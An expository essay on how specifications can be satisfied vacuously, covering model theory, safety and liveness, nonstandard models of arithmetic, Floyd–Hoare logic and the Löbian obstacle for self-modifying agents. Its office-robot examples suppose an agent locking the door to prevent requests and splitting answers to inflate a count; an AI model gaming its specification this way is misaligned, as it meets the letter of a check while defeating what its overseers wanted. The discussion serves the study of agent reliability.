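# How a goal specification can be satisfied vacuously or at points that are never reached

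## Specifications, and what it means to satisfy one

A specification is a statement of what must be true for a system to count as having succeeded. Engineers write specifications for circuits and traffic lights, and programmers write them as tests or as theorems to prove. A machine-learning system may also learn one from examples without anyone writing it down. In all of these cases, the system succeeds if the statement is true, even if it is true because of circumstances that its author never considered and would not have accepted.

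A smoke alarm that must sound at every fire has a perfect record in a building that has never had a fire, even if the alarm has no battery. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which a specification holds because the thing its author wanted to test is absent or plays no part. Other specifications go wrong because success may occur only at a step that is never reached, or because a state may contain so little that nothing in it could violate a requirement. Logicians developed most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these cases, and engineers later adopted it.

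### Satisfaction and models

In logic, satisfaction is a relation between a sentence and a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until someone specifies what "he" and "them" refer to. Let "he" be Alfonso Arblaster and "them" the pigeons in his loft. These objects and classes, with labels that tie them to the words, make up a structure. If the sentence is true under this reading, the structure satisfies the sentence and is a model of it. Logicians write I ⊨ S for "the interpretation I is a model of the sentence S". Every sentence therefore divides its possible interpretations into models and non-models.

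Someone who writes a sentence usually has one structure in mind, called the intended model. Other structures that also make the sentence true are called unintended, or nonstandard, models. For example, "Alfonso is killing everything in the loft" is true if the loft is empty, even if Alfonso is asleep.

Scientists and logicians use the word "model" in nearly opposite ways. A scientist who models the tides writes a theory of them, so the model is the description, whereas in logic the model is the thing that fits the description. Engineers who check a circuit with software often call their description of the circuit a model too, and a language model is an AI system. From here on, "model" by itself has the logician's sense, "the design" means the thing that a checking program examines, and AI systems are called "AI systems", "language models" or "agents".

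### Why an empty room passes inspection

In classical logic, "every X is Y" is true when there are no Xs, because it means only that no X fails to be Y. If an in-tray is empty, it is true both that every request in it is answered and that every request in it is unanswered. The two statements do not conflict, and together they imply that the tray is empty. In Aristotle's logic, "every X is Y" implied that some X exists. Modern logic dropped that implication, and most programming languages follow modern logic. Python's `all()` function, which checks whether every item in a list is true, returns `True` for an empty list.

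Conditionals obey the same rule. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. General statements depend on this, although it sounds wrong in conversation. For every whole number x, if x is greater than 5, then x is greater than 3. When x is 2, both halves are false, and when x is 4, only the first half is false. If either instance counted as false, the general statement would be false too. Some logicians have built other conditionals to avoid vacuous truths, but the usual specification languages keep the classical one.

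The empty tray can satisfy a specification built from "every" and "if", but not one built from "some". "Some request has an answer" is false of the empty tray because it needs a witness, which here is an actual request with its answer.

### Traces, safety and liveness

For a system that acts over time, the structure is a course of events. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each reached from the one before by a single step. A program that stops counts as repeating its last state for ever. Such a sequence is a trace. A property is a set of traces, and a program has the property if all the traces it can produce belong to the set. A design with contradictory constraints may have no traces, and then it vacuously has every property. Real machines do not run for ever, but Lamport, in *Liveness*,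 defends infinite traces as a convenient abstraction, like the infinite set of integers.

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and the examples here need only three of them.

- **X p** ("next p") is true at a step if p is true at the step after it. Geatti and Montanari, in *Linear Temporal Logic*, gloss it as "tomorrow".
- **F p** ("eventually p") is true at a step if p is true at that step or at some later one.
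- **G p** ("always p") is true at a step if p is true at that step and at all later ones.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) defines F p to mean that p holds from position j for some natural number j, and G p to mean that p holds from position j for every natural number j. If there were no positions to consider, F p would therefore be false and G p would be true. The range of j also matters, as explained below.

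Properties of traces come in two basic kinds. Informally, a safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define both formally. Let P be the property, σ a whole trace, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence of states and β any infinite continuation.

- P is a **safety property** if, whenever σ violates P, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by β violates P for every β. Each violation shows up at some finite point, and nothing later can mend it.
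- P is a **liveness property** if, for every α, there is some β such that α followed by β satisfies P. No finite stretch of behaviour, however bad, rules out success.

The formula G(call → X light) requires the indicator to be lit at the next step whenever somebody calls a lift. It is a safety property, because if the indicator is dark at the step after a call, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The requirement that a program eventually stops is a liveness property, because a program that has not stopped yet may still do so.

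Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Total correctness, for instance, combines partial correctness (if the program stops, its result is right) with termination (the program does stop). Any program that runs forever is partially correct. Lamport gives a similar example for mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section of their code at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever enters the critical section satisfies this rule trivially.

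Doing nothing is thus often enough for safety. It is not enough for liveness, but nobody can detect a liveness failure by watching the program. Lamport responds to the complaint that knowing a program will eventually stop is useless if it might first run for a billion years. Part of his answer is that a program that never stops will not stop within a billion years either, so a liveness failure is worth knowing about. He also observes that requiring the program to stop within a billion years is a safety property, because an observer could detect a violation by waiting that long, and the same is true of any other deadline.

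### An office robot

Suppose that the owner of an office buys a robot and writes two requirements for it.

1. G(request → F answer): the robot eventually answers every request.
2. F press: at some time the robot presses a certain button on the wall.

In the intended model, people make requests, the robot answers them, and it eventually presses the button. Both requirements are liveness properties. Any finite stretch of the robot's behaviour, however idle, can be extended by one step in which it answers every outstanding request and presses the button. If no more requests arrive after that, the resulting trace satisfies both requirements. No finite record of the robot's behaviour can therefore show that it has violated either one.

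Suppose that nobody ever makes a request. Requirement 1 then holds at every step because its first half is false at every step. Alpern and Schneider note that a "leads-to" property, on which any event of one type must eventually bring an event of another, holds on a trace that contains neither. Gurfinkel and Chechik, who use the example of a request that needs an acknowledgement, add that when the environment controls the requests, the environment alone makes the requirement true. Any robot would pass in such an office, even a broken one. Computer scientists call it antecedent failure when an "if A then B" requirement holds because A never happens. The owner assumed that people would ask for things. This is an environment assumption, something that a specification takes for granted about the world outside the system. Requirement 1 also doesn't distinguish a quiet office from one in which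 the robot has prevented requests by locking the door. In both cases the tested condition never arises, which is the first route to unintended success.

The second route concerns the button. Suppose that on every day the robot has not yet pressed the button but is going to press it later. If the steps are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the button is up at all of them, then F press is false and the run does not satisfy requirement 2. The endless delay can still pass for success in two ways. First, the requirement has no deadline, so a robot that decides every morning to press the button tomorrow has not violated it by any given date, and its plan always includes a press. Second, the steps may be open to misinterpretation. If a reasoner describes time by axioms, and the axioms have a model containing nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number, then F press can be true in that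 model with the press at a nonstandard step, which no real run reaches.

In the last case, the office is empty. The staff have gone, and the robot's battery is flat. It has fallen against the wall and is holding the button down. Because there are no requests and the button is down, this single state, repeated forever, satisfies both requirements from the first moment. The third route is through such degenerate solutions, which are empty, constant or trivial answers that meet every clause of a specification. The routes can overlap, since the empty office also satisfies requirement 1 through antecedent failure, but degenerate solutions don't require antecedent failure. A robot in a busy office might send the same answer at every step, regardless of what anyone had asked or whether anyone had asked at all. The tested condition would then arise all day, and the constant output would still satisfy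 requirement 1.

Ball and Kupferman illustrate this in *Vacuity in Testing* with a formula of the same shape, G(¬req ∨ F ack), where "req" is a request and "ack" an acknowledgement. Two stronger formulas each imply it. G ¬req is true if no request ever comes, and GF ack is true if acknowledgements keep coming forever, regardless of requests. A system that satisfies either one also satisfies the original, even if its acknowledgements have no connection to requests. Whoever wrote the specification presumably cared about that connection.

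### Two neighbouring faults

Some disappointing successes don't belong to any of the three routes. The robot might listen to each request, work on it, and give a wrong answer. The specification is then exercised but too weak, because it lacks a clause requiring the answers to be right. Ball and Kupferman call this a question of completeness, which remains open even after a design has passed and the pass has been shown not to be vacuous. They add that the designer has probably also overlooked any behaviour missing from the specification, since the designer is often the person who wrote it. In *Sanity checks in formal verification*, Kupferman (2006) argues that the checks for the two faults are fundamentally similar, as the vacuity check alters the specification, the completeness check alters the design, and both then repeat the verification. The repairs differ, however, since an office where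 nobody asks for anything needs a request, while wrong answers call for another clause in the specification.

The border between a degenerate solution and one that merely benefits from a lenient specification is not perfectly sharp, because the same missing condition can allow both. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, not that it be a rearrangement of the input. A program that sorts properly but discards duplicates passes because the specification is too lenient, though it still does real work. A program that always returns the empty list also passes, but it is a degenerate solution because the input plays no part in the result.

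A measure that is a poor proxy for what was wanted has another kind of fault. Suppose the owner gives up on formulas and rates the robot by its answers per hour. The requests are real and the count is accurate, but a robot that cuts each answer into ten pieces scores ten times as well without helping anyone more. The fault lies in the relation between the number and the help it stood for, which may be close among ordinary robots and break down once a robot works to raise the number. This fault is a matter of degree, whereas a vacuous pass has no degrees in this sense and may require no effort.

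### Consistent and sound

The second route depends on what a theory can prove about steps and numbers, where consistency and soundness are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a theory as consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A theory is sound, as the word is used here, if its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers.

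A theory whose only axiom is "there is a largest number" is consistent, because the axiom is true in a structure whose only numbers are 0, 1 and 2, and a theory with a model cannot prove a contradiction. But the axiom is false of the natural numbers, so the theory is unsound. A theory whose only axiom is "every number has a larger one" is sound, because the axiom is true of the natural numbers and valid deduction never leads from truth to falsehood. Every sound theory is also consistent, because a contradiction is never true.

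A richer set of axioms does not close the gap. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* has an exercise on adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction". The enlarged theory is still consistent. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove the axiom's negation, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules that out. Yet the axiom is false. It claims that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction, and no ordinary number does, so in any model of the enlarged theory that number must be nonstandard. The statement "There is a step at which the robot presses the button" has the same logical form.

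## Programs that halt only at a nonstandard time

The robot's button press can fall at a step that no real run reaches only if the axioms about steps are true in a structure with more steps than the ordinary 0, 1, 2 and so on. Peano arithmetic (PA) has models with such extra numbers, and they are not hard to build, although PA's principle of induction might seem to rule them out. Under this principle, if a formula is true of 0, and its truth for any number carries over to the next number, then it is true of every number.

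### A model with extra numbers

1. Add a new name, c, to the language of arithmetic, together with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on, one for each ordinary number.
2. Take any finite selection from PA and the new axioms. It contains only finitely many of the new ones, so some n is the largest number that c has to exceed. The ordinary numbers satisfy the whole selection if c stands for n + 1.
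3. Apply the compactness theorem of first-order logic, by which a set of axioms has a model if each of its finite parts has one. The reason is that a set without a model proves a contradiction. A proof has finitely many lines and uses finitely many axioms, so some finite part would already be contradictory.
4. The whole set therefore has a model. It obeys every axiom of PA, and its element c is larger than every ordinary number.

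Stronger axioms don't help. The same steps work if PA gives way to the set of all first-order sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers. The resulting model agrees with the ordinary numbers on every sentence of arithmetic and still contains c. (Second-order logic, which also quantifies over sets of numbers, can exclude c, but at a price.)

The element c is one of many nonstandard numbers, not infinity. PA proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so the model also contains c − 1, c − 2 and so on, as well as c + 1 and c + 2. None of these is ordinary, because finitely many steps from an ordinary number always lead to another ordinary number. So c lies in a block of numbers ordered like the integers, with no first or last member. The number 2c lies in a later block, because it is c steps after c. Either c or c + 1 is even, and half of that even number lies in an earlier block.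 There is also a third block between any two blocks, which contains the midpoint of a number from each (rounded if necessary).

*Completeness of Hoare Logic over Nonstandard Models* (Xu, Sui and Zhang, 2017) states the resulting order exactly for countable models. The ordinary numbers come first, followed by pairs (q, a), where the rational number q gives the block and the integer a gives the place within it. The order compares q first and then a. Addition and multiplication are much harder to describe, and by Tennenbaum's theorem no program can compute either in a countable nonstandard model.

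There is no smallest nonstandard number, because subtracting 1 from any of them gives another. But PA proves that if a formula is true of any number, there is a smallest number it is true of. So no formula can be true of exactly the nonstandard numbers, or of exactly the ordinary ones. Therefore, in a nonstandard model, a formula that is true of every ordinary number is also true of some nonstandard number (the overspill principle). Xu and colleagues point out that a richer first-order vocabulary makes no difference. If a formula θ picked out the ordinary numbers in every model of some theory, the compactness argument would produce a model with an element that satisfied θ but differed from every ordinary number.

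The robot's owner therefore cannot fix "the robot presses the button at some step" by adding "and I mean an ordinary step", because no formula of first-order logic expresses that condition.

### A machine that searches for a contradiction

Suppose the owner programs the robot to go through all the proofs of PA one by one, and to press the button and halt as soon as it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. To state in arithmetic that this program halts, a logician encodes each state of the program as a number, and then encodes a list of states as a single number. "The program halts" becomes the sentence H, "there is a number that encodes a list of states that begins with the starting state, follows the program's rules at each step, and ends with a halting state". H amounts to the statement that PA is inconsistent.

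If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem PA + H is also consistent, so it has a model M. Because H is an axiom, PA + H proves that the program halts, and M contains a number that encodes a halting run. But in reality the program has not halted by any ordinary step n. For each such n, PA can prove this by writing out the first n steps, so it is also true in M. The halting run in M is therefore longer than every ordinary number, and the halt comes at a nonstandard time. A real robot starts at step 0 and moves on one step at a time, so it never reaches the halt and never presses the button.

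PA + H proves that the program halts at some step. For each of the steps 0, 1, 2, and so on, it also proves that the program does not halt at that step. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. It is still consistent in the ordinary sense, because a proof of a contradiction would have to use infinitely many of these theorems.

M can contain a derivation of 0 = 1 even though the axioms of PA are true in M, because M also has nonstandard "axioms". PA has infinitely many axioms, since induction supplies one for each formula, and a program can list them. Hamkins (2018), in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm*, writes PA_k for the axioms that appear by stage k of the list. By a theorem of Mostowski that he uses, PA proves the consistency of PA_k for each standard k, so no derivation of 0 = 1 in M can use only axioms from standard stages. By overspill, PA_k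 is also consistent in M for some nonstandard k. The derivation that stops the robot must therefore use an "axiom" from beyond that stage, which nobody could ever write down.

A deadline removes the difficulty. "The program halts within a billion steps" is false, and PA can refute it by calculation, so no consistent theory that contains PA proves it. This is the counterpart in logic of Lamport's observation that a deadline turns termination into a safety property.

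### When a nonstandard halt matters

Every consistent first-order theory that contains PA has nonstandard models, so their existence cannot by itself be a defect. Some of these models, such as the one built above from all the true sentences, agree with the ordinary numbers on all sentences of arithmetic. If a program with an ordinary code and an ordinary input halts in such a model, the sentence stating that it halts is also true of the ordinary numbers, so the program really halts, at some ordinary step n. The model contains that same finite run, and the program's rules allow only one run from a given start, so the halt in the model also comes at step n rather than at a nonstandard step.

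The restriction to ordinary inputs is necessary. Xu and colleagues consider a program that sets y to 0, then loops, adding 1 to y while y is less than x. If x is nonstandard, the loop halts after x steps with y equal to x, even in a model where exactly the same sentences are true as in the ordinary numbers. This is harmless because no user can enter a nonstandard number.

If a program halts, PA can prove it by writing out the run, so the program halts in every model of PA. The only possible error about halting in a model is therefore a program that halts there, at a nonstandard time, but actually runs forever. The test for a theory is whether it proves that any such program halts.

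Halting claims are Σ₁ (Sigma-1) sentences, which state that some number has a property that a bounded calculation can check. A theory is Σ₁-sound if every Σ₁ sentence it proves is true of the ordinary numbers. This condition is weaker than soundness and stronger than consistency. Every sound theory is Σ₁-sound, but a Σ₁-sound theory may still prove false sentences that are more complicated. Every Σ₁-sound theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false halting claims. A consistent theory need not be Σ₁-sound, as PA + H shows.

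PA alone proves neither that the contradiction-searching robot halts nor that it doesn't. PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" proves that it never halts, and PA + H proves that it does. If PA is sound, all three theories are consistent and only PA + H fails to be Σ₁-sound, so testing them for contradictions would not reveal the problem. Anyone who accepts a proof that something will eventually happen is relying on the theory being Σ₁-sound, which consistency does not guarantee. A chain of agents that each trust their successor's proofs can fail for this reason.

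### Program proofs and nonstandard runs

A claim that a program halts requires only that a halting step exist, so adding nonstandard steps makes it easier to satisfy. Adding them makes partial correctness harder to satisfy, because the program could halt at one of them with a wrong output. In the late 1970s, logicians in Budapest found that nonstandard steps explain which programs the usual proof method can handle.

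The method goes back to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. Csirmaz (1980), in *Remarks on Floyd-Hoare Derivability*, gives it a compact form. He treats a program as a function p that takes the current contents of the registers, x, to their next contents, p(x). The program has halted if p(x) = x. To show that an input condition guarantees an output condition, the prover looks for a formula Φ, usually called an invariant, and derives three statements from a background theory T:

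- if x satisfies the input condition, then Φ(x);
- if Φ(x), then Φ(p(x));
- if Φ(x) and p(x) = x, then x satisfies the output condition.

If T is true, a program with such a proof never halts with a wrong output. But some correct programs have no such proof. In *Completeness of Floyd Logic*, Andréka and Németi (1978) prove a theorem they call "Necessity of nonstandard time". It applies to any theory T that contains PA, is true of the ordinary numbers and has axioms that a program can list. For each such T, there is a program with an output condition that no Floyd–Hoare proof from T establishes. Yet in every model of T, the program satisfies the condition whenever it halts at an ordinary step, and it always halts at an ordinary step if its data are ordinary.

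The missing cases are runs that go on past the ordinary steps. Andréka and Németi index a run by all the elements of a model of T, nonstandard ones included, and impose two conditions. Each state must follow from the one before by the program's rules, and the run must obey induction, so that any formula that is true of the first state, and whose truth carries over from each state to the next, is true of every state. They call such a run a continuous trace. Their completeness theorem states that a program has a Floyd–Hoare proof from T exactly when its output is right on all continuous traces in all models of T. (The 1978 version adds one axiom about coding sequences to PA, and later versions need only PA.)

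The second condition matters because a nonstandard block has no first step, so the rule that each state follows from the previous one never connects the block to the ordinary steps. Without induction, a register the program never touches could hold 0 at every ordinary step and 5 at every nonstandard step. Induction forbids this because "the register holds 0" is true at the start and each step preserves it. In Németi's *Nonstandard Runs of Floyd-Provable Programs*, the condition appears as a kind of continuity in time, meaning that if a first-order property changes during a run, there is a step at which it changes.

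However, induction cannot rule out a change that no formula expresses. Németi gives an example in a language that has only zero, successor and predecessor. The background theory consists of all the sentences in this language that are true of the ordinary numbers, so none of its axioms are false. The program counts one register down from its input to zero while counting another up from zero. When it halts, the second register should equal the input.

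Németi runs this program in a structure that has the ordinary numbers followed by a single block of nonstandard ones. The input d is in that block. At each ordinary step n, the first register holds d − n and the second holds n. At the nonstandard step d − n, the first holds n and the second holds d − n, so the program halts at step d with the right output. Now suppose the second register holds one more than before at every nonstandard step, and nothing else changes. Each step still follows the program's rules, but the program halts with d + 1. No step adds the extra 1, and Németi proves that no formula of the language can detect it. The altered run is therefore continuous, and the program has no Floyd–Hoare proof from this theory, even though it is correct on every ordinary input.

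A richer language rules out more runs. Németi notes that once the language has a symbol for "less than", even the first of these runs is no longer continuous. The formula "the second register is less than the first" is true at every ordinary step and false at every nonstandard one, so its truth value changes, but there is no step at which the change happens. The same test also rules out the faulty run.

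Csirmaz defines a run as a set of states that contains the starting state, is closed under the program and obeys induction, with no mention of the order of steps. With this definition the completeness theorem holds for every theory, even one that does not contain PA. If the theory does contain PA and a formula singles out the starting state, a run has at most one halting point. Without multiplication, a run can have more than one. Csirmaz's example is a program that finds the square root of a² by subtracting the successive odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on and counting the subtractions. Here a is a nonstandard number divisible by every ordinary number except 0. A single run then has two halting points, both with the count at a. The remainder is 0 at one, which is correct, and a at the other. This can happen because formulas with addition alone can express little about a number beyond its size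 and its remainders on division, and a leaves the same remainders as 0.

Andréka and Németi later worked with Ildikó Sain on a logic in which time is an explicit part of the structure. In *A Complete Logic for Reasoning about Programs via Nonstandard Model Theory I*, they use structures that contain times, data and register histories, along with a function that gives the content of each register at each time. They did this because programs running in standard time had no acceptable proof system, even for a very small part of the language. In a later survey, *Changing a semantics* (2014), Andréka, van Benthem and colleagues trace this problem to the assumption that processes run along the natural numbers. Once time is explicit, axioms can describe it, from those of a simple order up to the whole of PA, and the logic has a complete proof system whose proofs a computer can check.

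This also let them measure the strength of Floyd's method. According to Andréka and Németi's *Abstracts for publications in nonstandard dynamic logic*, the method is equivalent to induction over time for formulas that do not quantify over times. Induction proves nothing more if the formulas can also compare earlier and later times, but it goes beyond Floyd's method if they can add times together or quantify over them. If the theory of the data contains PA, however, even full induction over time proves nothing more, presumably because numbers can then encode whole runs. Xu and colleagues reach a similar result by admitting only those runs that a number in the model can encode. They prove that Hoare's rules are sound and complete for these runs, and that the resulting account of programs is equivalent to the Hungarian one.

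Nonstandard time leaves Floyd–Hoare proofs as trustworthy as before, because they cover the real runs as well as the nonstandard ones. Since a proof has to cover both, some correct programs have no proof. Proofs of termination need more care, because the logic with explicit time can also prove that a program halts at some time, and that time may be nonstandard in some models. If the axioms are true of real runs, the real runs are among the models, so the program really halts. If the axioms include something like H, the proof gives no assurance that the program really halts.

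### One program with any output in some model

The contradiction-searching robot never acts in reality, and in a nonstandard model it does only one thing. The set theorist Hugh Woodin found a program that can be made to do anything by choosing the right model. Let T be a consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. Hamkins states Woodin's theorem as follows, where e is a program that prints numbers.

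- PA proves that e prints only finitely many numbers.
- If T is true of the ordinary numbers, e prints nothing when someone really runs it.
- In that case, for every finite list of numbers, T has a model in which e prints exactly that list.
- If e prints the list s in some model of T, and t is a longer list that begins with s, then it is possible to add further numbers above all those of the model so that T remains true and e prints exactly t.

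Hamkins also gives a simpler proof, and credits Volodya Shavrukov with an essentially similar argument in an email of 2012. Let T_k be the axioms of T that appear by stage k of their listing. In its first stage, the program e searches for a proof, from any T_k, that refutes a statement of the form "e prints the list s at this stage and nothing afterward", where s can be any list. If e finds such a proof, it prints s and goes on to the next stage. Each later stage searches for the same kind of proof, but k must be smaller than at the stage before. The program has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

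The values of k keep falling, so only finitely many stages can succeed. That gives the first claim.

For the second, suppose that some stage succeeds, and consider the last one that does. At that stage, e found a proof that it would not print this list and then stop, and it then did so. The axioms in T_k therefore prove something false, which is impossible if T is true of the ordinary numbers. In other models of T, Mostowski's theorem implies only that no T_k with an ordinary k can prove such a statement when it is false in the model, so each successful stage must have used a nonstandard k.

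The third claim follows from e's failure to find certain proofs. In a nonstandard model of T where e prints nothing, the first stage never succeeds. So for any list and any k, even a nonstandard k, the model contains no proof from T_k that e does not print the list and then stop. Within the model, T_k is therefore consistent with the statement that e prints exactly this list, and we can fix a nonstandard k for which this holds. A construction due to Leon Henkin turns a consistent theory into a structure that satisfies it. When Hamkins carries it out inside the model, the result extends the old model upwards. Because k is larger than every ordinary number, T_k includes every real axiom of T, so the new structure is a model of T in which e prints exactly the chosen list. The fourth claim follows in the same way, using a nonstandard k below all those that e has used so far. Such a k always exists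 because there is no smallest nonstandard number.

Hamkins reports that Albert Visser compared the program to the exile in an older proof-theory argument, who may enter a country only after proving that he will eventually move on. Similarly, the program prints a list only after finding a proof that this list will not be its final output. In a model where the program prints anything, the last such proof is wrong.

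The theorem also applies to any infinite sequence of ordinary numbers, even one that no computer could produce. For each sequence, T has a model in which the same program e has an output that begins with the whole sequence and ends at some nonstandard place.

Suppose that the office robot runs e with PA as the theory T, and that each printed number is an instruction to its arm, with 1 meaning "press the button". For any finite schedule of movements, it is consistent with PA that the robot carries out exactly that schedule. The owner could add the axiom "the robot presses the button three times and stops" without contradiction, or instead add one with a different number of presses, but if PA is true of the ordinary numbers, the arm never moves.

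Σ₁-soundness matters here too, because Hamkins proves that e prints nothing in any model where the sentence "T is Σ₁-sound" is true. If e did print something in such a model, there would be a last successful stage. The model would contain a proof that e reached that stage, supplied by the computation itself, and also the proof that this stage is not the last. Together they prove that another stage will succeed. That is a halting claim, and it is false in the model, which contradicts Σ₁-soundness.

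Hamkins then describes a theory which proves that a program produces output, although the program never does. Let σ be a sentence stating that e succeeds in at least one stage when it works from the theory PA + σ. A standard lemma shows that such self-referential sentences exist. If PA + σ were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so a real run of e would soon find a suitable proof and σ would be true. But then PA + σ would be a true theory (granting that PA is), which is impossible for an inconsistent theory. So PA + σ is consistent. However, σ is false of the ordinary numbers, because if it were true, PA + σ would be true as well, and e prints nothing when its theory is true. The program succeeds at some stage in every model of PA + σ, but it searches forever when it is actually run.

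## Agents that trust their successors and never act

An agent that plans to act through future versions of itself has to judge whether these successors will act well. The simplest way is to assume that whatever a successor proves is true. Axioms that include this assumption have the same defect as PA + σ, but the agent has a better reason to adopt them, since σ exists only to make a point about the program e.

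### A button with no deadline

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares examine this assumption with a two-part agent. One part suggests an action, along with a proof that it is at least as good as a fixed fallback action. The other checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the fallback. So if the theorems of its theory are true, the agent never does worse than the fallback. An action may include rewriting the agent's own code, which must pass the same test.

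Suppose the office robot's only goal is that somebody presses the wall button at some time, and its fallback is to press the button now. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation the next morning, with the same code. The robot can then reason that if it waits today, tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that a press will come later still. Either way there will be a press, so waiting is as good as pressing. The robot waits, repeats this reasoning every morning, and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

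It is true that tomorrow's robot will either press or have a proof. The doubtful step is the one from "the successor has a proof" to "what it has proved is true". Let T be the theory that today's robot uses and T′ the theory of its successor, and write □p for the sentence of arithmetic that states "T′ proves p". The step requires T to contain the **trust schema**, which has one axiom for every sentence p:

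□p → p

Fallenstein and Soares show how the schema lets an agent approve its successor. The agent wants to prove that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's own fallback. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will either take the fallback or have a proof that its action is no worse. The schema lets the agent infer from the existence of such a proof that the action is no worse, which completes the argument. Without the schema, the agent cannot approve even an obviously harmless rewrite.

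### When both agents use the same theory

The natural choice is for the agent and its successor to use the same theory, so that T = T′. When p is 0 = 1, the schema becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to saying that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is sharper, because it concerns each sentence separately. If T proves □p → p for some sentence p, then T already proves p. It follows from Gödel's theorem in a few steps:

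1. Suppose T proves □p → p. Then T + ¬p proves that T does not prove p.
2. If T does not prove p, then T + ¬p is consistent, because any contradiction derived from ¬p would amount to a proof of p. T can carry out this reasoning itself.
3. So T + ¬p proves that T + ¬p is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T + ¬p is therefore inconsistent.
4. Since ¬p leads to a contradiction in T, T proves p.

A theory can thus prove "if p is provable in this theory, then p is true" only if it also proves p, so a theory that proves this for every p proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a theory would prove that the new fallback policy is the worst possible policy.

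To see the collapse in the button example, let p be the statement "the robot will press the button tomorrow or later". The robot has to stop searching for proofs at some point, so it waits if it finds a reasonably short proof of p and presses the button otherwise. Because its situation never changes, it does the same thing every morning. So p is true exactly when it has no short proof. This makes p similar to the sentence Gödel used for his first incompleteness theorem, which is true exactly when it has no proof at all.

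Adding □p → p to the theory T makes T inconsistent. If the search finds a proof of p, then p is true by the new axiom. If the search fails, the robot presses, so p is also true. This argument is a short proof of p, so the robot finds it and waits forever. But T can also verify by calculation that the search succeeds and that the robot therefore never presses, so T proves both p and its negation.

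Suppose instead that the robot uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without the trust schema. If ZFC had a short proof of p, the robot would find it every morning and p would be false. ZFC could also prove that p is false, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, the search fails and the robot presses the button on the first morning, because without trust in its successor it has no proof that waiting is safe.

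But the same lack of trust stops it from approving good rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) gives an example in which a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence on which the machine could act. The machine now knows that the sentence is provable but cannot conclude that it is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though the result of the check is already known. Fallenstein and Soares see the obstacle as the way the procrastination paradox is solved in ZFC, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

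The obstacle can arise even when reasoning is limited. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem, due to Critch, for searches that consider only proofs up to a given length. Two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect, and each copy cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Finding a proof of the sentence "the other copy cooperates" makes it true. With a large enough limit on length, Löb's theorem guarantees the welcome result that both searches succeed and both copies cooperate. By contrast, finding a proof of the robot's sentence p makes p false.

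The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, including S4, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and it offers two weaker logics that avoid this. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a related limit: a machine that knows only truths cannot know both that it is truthful and which program it is. It can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which, as Reinhardt conjectured and Carlson proved. That is little help to an agent that has to examine its successor's code, because even in the easiest case, where the successor's code is unchanged, the agent would be examining its own program.

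### A different theory for each successor

Each agent could use a different theory, so that no theory has to include the trust schema for itself. Agent 0 uses T₀, agent 1 uses T₁, and so on without end, and each Tₙ includes the trust schema for the next theory, Tₙ₊₁. Löb's theorem then does not immediately make any of these theories inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built a consistent series of this kind, but Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that it is unsound.

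A cleverer construction would not have avoided this problem. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. Yudkowsky set out the theorem in a 2013 note on the procrastination paradox.

One proof uses the button example. Let E(n) be the sentence "agent n or some later agent presses the button". Agent n searches for a proof of E(n + 1) in Tₙ. If it finds one, it waits. Otherwise, it presses the button. Suppose each search is long enough to find the proof in the third step below.

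1. Tₙ can analyse the code of agent n + 1. It proves that agent n + 1 either presses or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ of E(n + 2).
2. If agent n + 1 presses, E(n + 1) is true. If it has the proof instead, the trust schema gives E(n + 2), and E(n + 2) implies E(n + 1).
3. So Tₙ proves E(n + 1).
4. This holds for every ordinary number n. Every agent therefore finds its proof and waits, nobody ever presses, and E(n + 1) is false for every n.

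Each theory in the series thus proves a sentence that is false of the ordinary numbers, so the ordinary numbers are not a model of any of them. If the theories are consistent, they have only nonstandard models.

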